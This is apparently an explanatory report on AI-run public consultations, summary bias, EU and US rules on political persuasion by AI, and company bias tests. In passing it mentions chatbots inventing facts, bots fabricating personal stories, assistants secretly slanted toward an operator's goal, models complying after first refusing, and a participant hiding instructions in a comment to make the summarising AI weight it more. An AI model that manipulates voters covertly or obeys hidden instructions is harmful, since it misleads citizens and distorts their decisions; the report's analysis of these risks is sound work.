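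When humans did the job, 47.4% of people were willing to take part, compared with 40.0% when an AI did it. The share who rated the expected quality above the midpoint of the scale was 56.9% with humans and 47.5% with AI. People were especially wary of AI that summarises contributions or maps arguments, the jobs researchers think suit it best. They rated AI about as highly as humans for fact-checking, although chatbots' tendency to make false claims is well documented. Of the 761 people who had shown no interest at least once, 45% gave distrust or fear of AI as their reason, and 13% said they preferred to deal with humans.

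The loss came mostly from people who already thought AI was risky. Those who saw benefits in it were about as willing to join either kind of discussion. An AI-run consultation could therefore attract people friendlier to AI than the public is, which matters most when the consultation is about AI. In May 2026 California's governor announced a statewide consultation on how AI affects work and the economy, according to a bill analysis for the California Legislature. If an AI ran a consultation like that, some of AI's strongest critics might stay away.

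The Germans had only read a sentence or two about each job, and people who have tried automated discussions are more positive. A platform built at Stanford University hosts video discussions in groups of about ten. Its software gives each speaker 45 seconds, prompts quiet members to speak and intervenes when someone is uncivil. In 2021, 962 Americans used it to discuss climate and energy policy. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* reports that they rated it at least as highly as people in other projects had rated human moderators. But they had all agreed to take part, so their ratings don't contradict the German survey.

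*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI hardly changed citizens' trust in government AI projects. Showing people one another's experiences may work better. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an experiment with 181 people that displayed the predicted support for a policy beside personal stories collected by an AI interviewer. People who explored the display trusted the process more and thought it more legitimate, even though every participant faced decisions they had opposed. This could help the losing side accept a decision whether or not it is fair.

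### Why approval is weak evidence

In Parisi and colleagues' charity experiment, participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where the AI shifted their donations. They also preferred the AIs that wrote the most. In a first study with three models, Gemini and GPT each wrote more than 500 words in a five-minute discussion, while the three humans together wrote about 100. Claude Haiku wrote 226 words and was the least popular. The models also differed in other ways, so length may not explain the preference, but an organiser who chose a facilitator by its ratings would have chosen one that wrote most of the words in the discussion.

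A trial in Finland provides better evidence on whether automated moderation distorts opinion. Researchers randomly assigned people to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without a human moderator. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) reports that opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. A trial in Nepal had mostly similar results.

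These results are reassuring about software that keeps time and lets the group vote on when to move on. They don't apply to an AI that summarises or drafts, because the Stanford software writes very little. It can still steer the discussion slightly, because when it prompts a quiet member it may suggest an argument that few people have raised, and somebody had to decide which arguments it would look for.

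### Where distortion can enter

Errors in choosing the question are hard to measure because there is no correct list of questions to compare with. An organiser who asks how to design a rent cap has already assumed that the city should have one. Organisers can publish who chose the question and let participants add their own. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, AB 2103, a bill on the state's consultation programme, would have barred outside funders from choosing topics.

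**Grouping opinions.** *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4o struggled to find sets of people who could agree on a statement, though it drafted good statements when given a group. The researchers therefore used a conventional clustering program to form the groups. Different methods can also put the same person in different groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) identified minority opinions both by asking people whether they differed from most Americans and by using software to look for unusual answers. The two sets overlapped by less than 10%. An organiser can run two methods and see who changes group.

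Participants in *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) complained that an AI facilitator seemed biased and followed up with only one or two of them. A version trained to choose when to speak took about a quarter fewer turns, and participants described it as patient and neutral, though their satisfaction barely changed. Organisers can count how often the AI addresses each person and run some groups without it to see whether they reach different conclusions.

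**Drafting.** An AI's wording may steer a group, and organisers can test for that by comparing drafts that lean opposite ways.

### What summaries leave out

Summarising is the step that researchers have measured most closely and that governments most want to automate. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 3,000 Americans wrote opinions on ten questions, and another 4,500 people rated AI summaries of those opinions. The researchers trained a small model to predict the ratings, then used it to score summaries by 18 language models from 0 to 1.

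Researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives to test how well models represent minorities. All 18 models represented people less well if they thought they were in the minority. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI, compared with at most 0.002 for groups picked at random. The tariff gap is substantial, since the best and worst models differed by only 0.07 in their overall scores.

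The scores are rough because the scoring model's correlation with human ratings was only 0.48, though averaging many scores removes some of the error. People who felt they were in the minority also tended to write hesitantly, so some of the gap may come from vague opinions that are hard to capture in any summary. The study didn't include scores for human-written summaries, and an official with 1,000 comments to read might do worse.

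The models' summaries improved as they were given more opinions, but only up to about 100. A council that feeds 5,000 comments into a model may therefore get a summary little better than one based on a good sample. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that summaries can also depend on the order of the comments. Order had no meaningful effect in the tests with 18 models, and an organiser can easily check whether it matters by shuffling the comments and summarising them again.

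### Checks an organiser can run

Several checks are cheap enough for a city council, but each misses something:

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trace each sentence of the summary to the comments behind it | Invented or exaggerated claims | Views that the summary omits |
| Pick comments at random and look for each one in the summary | Omitted views | Rare views, if the sample is small |
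| Ask participants how well the summary represents them | Groups that feel misrepresented | People who never took part |
| Repeat the summary with another model | One model's quirks | Faults that all the models share |
| Have a named official approve it | Errors that someone who knows the subject would notice | Omissions, if the official reads only the summary |

Organisers can find out what a summary leaves out by checking it against a random sample of comments. If landlords wrote 2% of the comments on the rent cap, a random sample of 100 would have an 87% chance of including at least one of theirs. Organisers often think first of tracing the summary's sentences back to comments, but that can't reveal what is missing.

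Participants' ratings are useful only if the organiser reports them separately for each group. If 900 tenants rate a summary 4 out of 5 and 100 landlords rate it 2, the average is 3.8, which hides the landlords' low rating. Running a second model wouldn't have revealed the loss of minority views either, since all 18 models had the same fault. Organisers also can't safely leave the checking to another general-purpose chatbot, because such models' ratings of summaries never correlated above 0.4 with people's ratings.

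Citizens may also want to know what happened to their comments after they were summarized. For consultations about AI systems, *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a public ledger that would link each contribution to the decisions it influenced.

### A guarantee for large groups

The method Fish and colleagues call generative social choice is mathematically guaranteed not to leave out any sufficiently large group of like-minded people. In 2025 it was the only AI method with a proven guarantee of this kind, according to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*. Unlike the Habermas Machine, it produces several statements, which can conflict.

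Suppose 100 residents write about the rent cap and the council wants five statements. Each statement will stand for 20 residents:

1. The method looks for the statement that some 20 residents would like best. It judges a statement by the lowest rating among its 20 strongest supporters.
2. It matches those 20 residents to the statement and sets them aside.
3. It repeats this with the remaining residents until it has five statements.

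Whenever 20 residents would all rate the same possible statement at least 5 on a scale from 0 to 6, the method guarantees that at least one of them gets a statement she rates 5 or higher. In the first round that matches any of these residents, all 20 are still available, so the method could choose the statement they would all rate at least 5. If it chooses a different one, all 20 residents matched to that statement must also rate it at least 5, and they include at least one of the original 20.

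In general, with *n* people and *k* statements, the guarantee covers every group of at least *n*/*k* people. It is weaker than it first sounds, because only one member of the group has to be well represented, and smaller groups are not covered. With 100 people and five statements, for example, a group of 19 is too small. Asking for 20 statements would protect groups as small as five, but officials would have more to read.

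The proof assumes that the language model can predict exactly how each resident would rate any statement and can always find the best statement for a group, but neither assumption is true. When Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 100 Americans' views on abortion, its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 86.7% of the time.

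A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves that the guarantee weakens gradually as the model's errors grow. If no prediction is off by more than *β* points and each generated statement falls short of the best one by at most *δ*, the guaranteed rating drops by 2*β* + *δ*. With *β* = 1 and *δ* = 0.5, a guaranteed rating of 5 falls in the worst case to 2.5, between "moderately" and "well" represented.

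The errors may also affect some groups more than others. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that language models predicted preferences more accurately for people who were younger, liberal or more educated. A guarantee that formally covers everyone equally would then be weaker for older, conservative and less educated residents.

The method did well in a pilot. Fish and colleagues produced five statements about abortion from 100 people's answers and showed the statements to another 100 people. Of these, 84 said the statement they were matched with captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. This is an impressive result on such a divisive subject, but it doesn't show whether people thought the five statements together gave a fair picture of the country.

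### Bowling Green's 25-year plan

The best-known American consultation to use AI took place in Bowling Green, Kentucky, whose county expects rapid growth. Jigsaw, a Google unit that had developed a tool called Sensemaker for analysing large numbers of comments, approached the county's elected leader, Doug Gorman, according to PBS. From 14 February to 17 March 2025, anyone who lived, worked or spent time in the county could say what they wanted to see there over the next 25 years.

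The consultation ran on Polis, an open-source platform where people post ideas and vote on other people's. Gizmodo's *A Kentucky Town Experimented With AI* notes that Polis has been particularly successful in Taiwan. After voting closed, Sensemaker sorted the ideas by theme and measured how much people agreed with each one, as Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8,000 residents' ideas* explains. Nearly 8,000 people contributed about 4,000 ideas and more than a million votes, and the AI's report divided the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics, according to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026).

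Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* says that the AI tool saved 28 days of work and that 83% of residents surveyed expected the report to lead to a better plan. Google sells the technology, and the survey measured residents' expectations, not the quality of the plan.

Gorman told the Bowling Green Daily News that he was pleased by the consensus on some of the larger ideas, such as redeveloping the riverfront, which had over 80% support. That figure counts only the people who chose to vote on the idea, who may not be typical of the county. They also didn't have to say what the county should give up to pay for it, which makes consensus much easier to reach.

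Officials used the results. The county set up groups of community leaders to recommend projects, and planners sorted residents' preferences under the headings of the area's comprehensive plan. MIT Technology Review's *A small US city experiments with AI* (2025) said the real test would be whether the government acts. Because the plan covers 25 years, the government could delay acting for a long time. Jigsaw has taken the idea national with a project called "We the People", according to WNKY, a local television station.

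### California's state programme

California's programme, Engaged California, began with survivors of the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. Over six months they discussed what their communities needed and helped write an action plan, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild*. Their priorities included better infrastructure, better communications and financial support. Weinberg (2025), in *The Promise and Potential of Engaged California*, judged that the pilot showed state-led engagement can be responsive, but also found things to improve.

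The state then asked its own employees how to make government more efficient. More than 1,400 took part over ten weeks, according to ACSS (2026), an association of state supervisors. The governor had already set the question in an executive order, which probably made their suggestions easier to use but kept them from choosing the subject.

An action plan doesn't show that anyone carried it out. AB 2103 would have made the programme permanent and required annual reports on what happened to the previous year's recommendations. Citizens could learn more about whether taking part was worthwhile from such a report than from any measure of how accurately an AI summarised what they said.

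### Fake and AI-written submissions

Participants can also manipulate a consultation. Campaign groups have long sent officials thousands of copies of the same letter. In *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), a study of public comments on rules proposed by the US Environmental Protection Agency, about a third of the comments counted belonged to clusters of near-identical letters. Counting each cluster only once didn't overturn the study's main findings, but that check works only because the letters look alike. A language model can write 1,000 letters that make the same demand in different words and with different life stories. The bots on Reddit showed how easily language models invent such stories.

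Fake accounts could also distort the votes. Bowling Green's ideas received about 250 votes each on average. With that many votes, about 85 fake accounts could have raised an idea's support from 60% to 70%. There is no sign that anyone did this, but it would have taken far less effort than winning over 85 residents.

A guarantee of representation could make the problem worse, because it protects fake groups as well as real ones. If someone added 25 fake residents with identical views to the 100 who wrote about the rent cap, the fake residents would make up a fifth of the 125 participants, and one of the method's five statements would have to represent them. A participant might also hide instructions in a comment telling the AI to give that comment more weight.

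Organisers should check that each participant is a real person who takes part only once, rather than try to detect AI-written text, since many honest people use AI to write. A tenant who speaks little English may need a chatbot's help to explain her problem, and her comment should count as much as anyone's. Inviting people at random, as citizens' assemblies do, makes it much harder to flood the process with fake participants, because nobody can volunteer 1,000 accounts. Organisers of an open consultation can check identities, though this may put off people who fear their landlord or employer will find out what they said. They can also recalculate the results without suspicious accounts and publish both versions.

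## Laws and company rules on political persuasion by AI

A council that runs a consultation has its own reasons to check its AI for bias. A campaign or chatbot company may have none, so voters depend on what the law requires and what AI developers allow. The European Union has detailed rules. In the United States, the Constitution prevents governments from regulating much political speech, so more depends on the companies' own rules.

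### EU rules and when they apply

Two EU laws matter most here, the AI Act of 2024 and a separate regulation on political advertising.

| Rule | What it does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Bans manipulative or deceptive AI that causes significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
| Political advertising regulation | Requires advertisements to carry a label and show who paid | 10 October 2025 |
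| AI Act, Article 50 | Requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, and deepfakes to carry a label | 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Annex III, point 8(b) | Puts extra duties on AI meant to influence votes | 2 December 2027 |

The last rule was due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU postponed it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because the technical standards and the national authorities weren't ready. Developers of older systems also got until 2 December 2026, a deadline that has only just passed, to mark AI-generated text, pictures and sound.

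France elects a president in April 2027, before the duties on vote-influencing AI begin. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market when the duties begin have to comply only if their makers substantially modify them. A party could therefore launch a chatbot in November 2027 and keep using the same design for years without complying.

### Four conditions for a ban

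The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out what has to be true before Article 5(1)(a) prohibits anything:

1. Someone puts the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they otherwise wouldn't have.
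4. This causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission first proposed to ban only subliminal techniques. The European Parliament pushed to ban manipulative and deceptive ones as well, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The resulting definition agrees with some philosophers' accounts of manipulation and not others. It doesn't require intent to manipulate, so the ban can cover an AI that picked up manipulative habits in training. The influence doesn't have to be hidden either, since the ban extends to techniques that people notice but can't resist. Condition 3 is closest to Tarsney's account, because it compares what people decided with what they would have decided if the system hadn't impaired their judgement.

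The European Commission makes an exception for chatbots that state falsehoods by accident, if the developer has warned users and built in safeguards. But the exception may not cover systems intended for sensitive settings, which the Commission says include elections. If the rent-cap chatbot invented an eviction statistic, the firm behind it couldn't count on the exception. Telling Ana only the true facts on one side might also satisfy condition 2. The Commission takes guidance from consumer law, under which accurate information can mislead because of how a seller presents it. However, the ban doesn't cover lawful persuasion, and one-sided campaigning is an ordinary form of persuasion.

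Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission cites the size of the fines as a reason to interpret the ban narrowly.

### Small effects on many voters

Condition 4 makes the ban hard to apply in politics. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and a distorted vote is none of these. It mentions harm to society only as something that may accompany them. The number of people affected helps determine whether harm is significant, but the guidelines also require the effects on individuals to be "always material and significant in each case".

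If five million voters use an assistant with a hidden slant, and the slant changes one vote in 200, it changes 25,000 votes, enough to decide many elections. A regulator would have to show that someone suffered significant harm, but none of those 25,000 voters was injured or lost money by voting differently.

The ban also covers harm to other people, so a lawyer could instead argue that the slant harmed tenants across the city, who might pay more if it defeated a rent cap. But the lawyer would have to show a plausible link from the chatbot's answers through the election result to the higher rents, and that the company could reasonably have foreseen it. Economists disagree about whether rent caps help tenants, which would make the link harder to show.

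Condition 3 creates a similar difficulty. The Commission wants a substantial impact on behaviour and usually judges this by the average member of the affected group, but the average user of this assistant would have voted the same way without it. The eight-week trial suggests that hidden influence in everyday use would be similarly tiny for each person, so the ban is worst at catching the form of covert persuasion that a company could most easily run at scale.

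There is good reason for a threshold, because without one officials would have to decide which political arguments distort voters' judgement, and some of those officials owe their jobs to the governing party. A narrower rule could forbid anyone to give an assistant a political goal without telling its users. Investigators could then look for the goal in the system prompt and training instructions, and they wouldn't have to prove harm or decide who was right about rents. They would still struggle with a slant that nobody had written down.

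### AI meant to influence votes

The rule due in December 2027 classes AI as high-risk if it is meant to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote, and if voters are directly exposed to its output. The system does not have to reach any threshold of harm. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), it also makes no difference whether the system succeeds in influencing voters or who uses it. The rule applies to influence on whether people vote as well as how they vote, so it would cover a chatbot like the ones in Lin and colleagues' US experiment, which gave the other candidate's supporters reasons to stay at home.

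High-risk AI is legal, and the Commission calls political influencing a legitimate activity but wants the systems used for it to be safe. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and meet accuracy standards. The accuracy standards would probably help voters most, because the persuasive chatbots made many false claims in experiments.

The Commission includes only AI that voters are directly exposed to, so it leaves out tools that draft slogans for party staff to review and send. A campaign could have AI write a thousand different forum comments and get volunteers to post them. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy asks the Commission to include software that analyses voter data when the results feed directly into messages to voters.

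A bigger weakness of the high-risk category is that it depends on the purpose the provider states. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider writes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. A company that secretly slanted its assistant would be unlikely to mention it there, so the category works best against campaigns that are open about their aims. The European Commission recognises this problem in its guidelines on the ban, where it distinguishes a system's manipulative objective from its official purpose.

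### Three chatbots under these rules

The tenants' group may use an openly partisan chatbot to argue for the rent cap. The chatbot has to make clear that it is an AI, and from December 2027 it would be high-risk, at least if it is new. The EU's political advertising regulation should also apply, since its definition of political advertising is broad, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2025). The regulation also covers sponsors based outside the EU and sets conditions on targeting people online. Because of it, Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU in October 2025. Campaigns there can therefore no longer recruit people to talk to a chatbot the way Chen and colleagues did, which makes persuasion by chatbot more expensive.

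**An assistant with a secret slant.** Users learn from the label required by Article 50 that they are talking to an AI, which they already know. They don't learn the assistant's goal, which is what made a difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. If the tenants' group paid for the slant, the advertising rules might require disclosure of the payment. It is less clear what would happen if the company slanted the assistant for its own reasons. The high-risk category requires a link to an election or referendum, so it wouldn't cover a chatbot that quietly promoted universal basic income when no vote on it was due.

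The European Commission counts an AI as high-risk if it is designed to compare a voter's views with the parties' positions and name the closest match. A general chatbot is not in this category if it has "sufficient safeguards", such as clearly declining to give voting advice or sticking to neutral facts. The Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of an election authority's chatbot that tells people when and where to vote.

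The Commission hasn't said how reliably a chatbot has to refuse. In NPR's test in New York, most of the chatbots refused at first but then complied. EPD interprets the draft guidelines as classifying a general chatbot as high-risk if it has no safeguard, but says this point is hard to find in the text and wants the Commission to specify what safeguards would be enough. The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

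A voting questionnaire with fixed scoring doesn't count as AI, so it is exempt from these duties even if it gives every voter the same recommendation as a chatbot would. The exemption is defensible because anyone can check a fixed formula. But the easiest way for a developer to comply is to have its chatbot refuse to give recommendations. Voters would then lose help in the obscure local contests where they most want it.

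The Commission's AI Office supervises assistants that a company builds on its own model and assistants inside the largest online platforms, according to Orrick. National authorities would normally handle enforcement against a firm that built the tenants' chatbot on another company's model.

### What American governments can and cannot require

The First Amendment protects political speech more strongly than any other kind. In 1995 the US Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. In *Citizens United* (2010), it let corporations spend freely on elections but upheld the requirement that political advertisements name their sponsor. Disclosure rules are therefore more likely than bans to survive a court challenge, but they could still fail.

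Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to influence someone's vote while deliberately misleading them into thinking it is human. An operator can comply just by disclosing that it is a bot. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two newer California laws on deceptive AI content in elections. One banned people from distributing such content near an election, and he found that it violated the First Amendment. The other required large platforms to remove or label the content, and he found that it conflicted with the federal law that shields websites from liability for what users post. Most state laws on election deepfakes only require labels, which makes them less vulnerable to legal challenge.

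These laws barely address a chatbot that argues for a candidate in its own words. A state could probably require it to identify itself and its sponsor. Requiring it to be balanced would be much harder, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that Florida couldn't make newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked. A company that openly ran a conservative or socialist chatbot could compare itself to a newspaper with an editorial line, but the comparison is weaker for a company that presents its assistant as neutral.

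The federal government has more freedom as a customer. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results.

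That allowance for disclosure is sensible, and would make a better general rule than neutrality. But the order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, so the government took a side on a question that divides Americans while demanding neutrality. The order covers only what agencies buy, but it may affect other customers too, because a developer that wants government contracts might find it easier to change one model for everyone than to maintain two.

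### What the companies allow

AI companies can restrict campaigning much more than an American government could, and their rules differ. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibited using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, as well as for interfering in elections or discouraging people from voting. Anthropic had a similar blanket ban until September 2025, when it began allowing ordinary political writing and research but kept its prohibitions on deceiving voters, disrupting elections and targeting voters for a campaign.

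Under OpenAI's rule, both the tenants' group and the landlords would have to find another supplier for their chatbots. The rule treats both sides the same, but it hurts the tenants more if the landlords can afford canvassers. Neither company's policy binds anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

Both companies also publish documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, within limits that OpenAI sets. The operator of a political chatbot may want votes when the user wants advice, so it can be unclear whose intent the model should follow. Honesty and human agency count against hiding the operator's aim. The 2025 version had a more specific rule, which allowed persuasive political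 writing for a broad audience but not content aimed at manipulating particular people or demographic groups.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says Claude should be fair to people across the political spectrum. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral words and keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. The constitution also limits how Claude may influence anyone. Claude can offer evidence and arguments, but can appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about, it should suspect that it is manipulating them.

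That last test is close to Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation as hidden influence, and a chatbot that slips in arguments about basic income seems to fail it. Yet Claude Sonnet 5 was one of two models used in Velez and colleagues' eight-week trial, and Claude Opus 4.6 usually agreed to argue for conspiracy theories in Costello and colleagues' experiments. Some compliance is reasonable, since people have good uses for one-sided writing. But a document describing how a model should behave isn't evidence that the model behaves that way when an operator tells it not to.

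Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's 2025 rule and the EU's advertising regulation all restrict targeting, although tailoring messages made little difference in the experiments. Limits on targeting still help by making it harder for a campaign to promise tenants one thing and landlords another. Requiring operators to test a persuasive chatbot's claims for accuracy would probably help more.

### When developers treat persuasion as dangerous

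Large developers publish safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, included persuasion, and the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for it. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and said it would deal with it through its ban on campaigning, the Model Spec and investigations of misuse.

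The revised framework was meant for severe harm, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuading voters doesn't fit that description well, so the decision to remove it is understandable. But like the EU ban, a framework limited to severe harm leaves out slight influence on millions of voters, which causes no casualties. The revision also moved persuasion from a process that could hold back a model to policies that apply mostly after release.

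In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, in a way that would likely cause severe harm. The company's test on 10,101 people could show whether one model influences people more than another, but not how large a change counts as substantial. Google DeepMind makes that judgement about its own products.

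Under EU rules, OpenAI must again assess some of this. It signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which requires signatories to assess their most capable models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. The code covers influence on large populations as well as on powerful individuals, so it suits elections better than a test that looks for severe harm to a single voter.

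### How companies measure even-handedness

Anthropic described its test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* in November 2025. The test gives a model the same task twice, from opposing political sides, for example by asking it to defend each party's health policy. Another model then judges whether the two answers are equally thorough and helpful. On 1,350 pairs of prompts covering 150 topics, the scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

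OpenAI published a different test in October 2025. The test used roughly 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to heavily loaded, to check for five faults, including giving a personal political opinion, covering only one side and inflaming a user's anger. The GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than earlier ones. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias, but this is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If 5% of answers were about politics, up to 0.2% of those could show such signs.

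A model can also score high and still favour one side. A score of 95% means that about 68 of 1,350 pairs were uneven. If those pairs are split equally between the two sides, the model is slightly inconsistent, but if all 68 favour the same side, it is biased. Alongside the average, companies should publish which side the failures favour and which topics they cluster in.

### Is even-handedness the right standard?

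Equal treatment is clearly right for some requests. If a model helps a Democrat write to her senator, it should help a Republican do the same with equal care. Equal treatment becomes a problem when one side has better evidence. For example, in Costello and colleagues' experiments, an instruction to be accurate weakened GPT-4o's case for conspiracy theories but hardly affected its case against them. A test that rewarded equally strong arguments would score GPT-4o lower with that instruction than without it.

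To prevent this, Anthropic's constitution tells Claude not to create false balance where the evidence is clear. The executive order also calls for both truth-seeking and neutrality. But someone has to decide which questions are settled, and partisans disagree about that too. A partial solution is to score effort and accuracy separately. A model could be required to explain both sides of the rent cap debate with equal care, without inventing anything for either, even if one case comes out weaker.

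Whoever writes the test also decides where the centre is. Pairs of left and right prompts suit a country with two big parties, and Anthropic said that its test concentrated on American politics. The Dutch regulator found that a chatbot in the Netherlands could treat left and right equally and still ignore most of the parties. A pair of prompts for and against the rent cap also leaves out residents who would rather the city built more homes. The centre shifts over time, so a view that hardly anyone held twenty years ago may now be one of the two recognised sides, and a model trained on an older idea of the centre will seem biased to people whose own idea of it has changed.

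Finally, the companies grade their own models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the main grading in Anthropic's test, and a model may fail to detect a slant that it shares. Two competitors still ranked above both Claude models, which is some evidence that this didn't badly distort the ranking. Anthropic also checked the results with GPT-5 as the grader and released its prompts so others could repeat the test. But developers can train a model to do well on published prompts, so outsiders also need questions that the companies haven't seen.

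Outsiders would also have to test the products that voters use, because a company usually tests its model with its own instructions or with none. In May 2025, a change to xAI's system prompt distorted Grok's answers, and an even-handedness score from the week before would not have reflected that. Similarly, if a firm bought a model that had scored 95% and added an instruction to oppose the rent cap, the score would not reflect the effect of that instruction.
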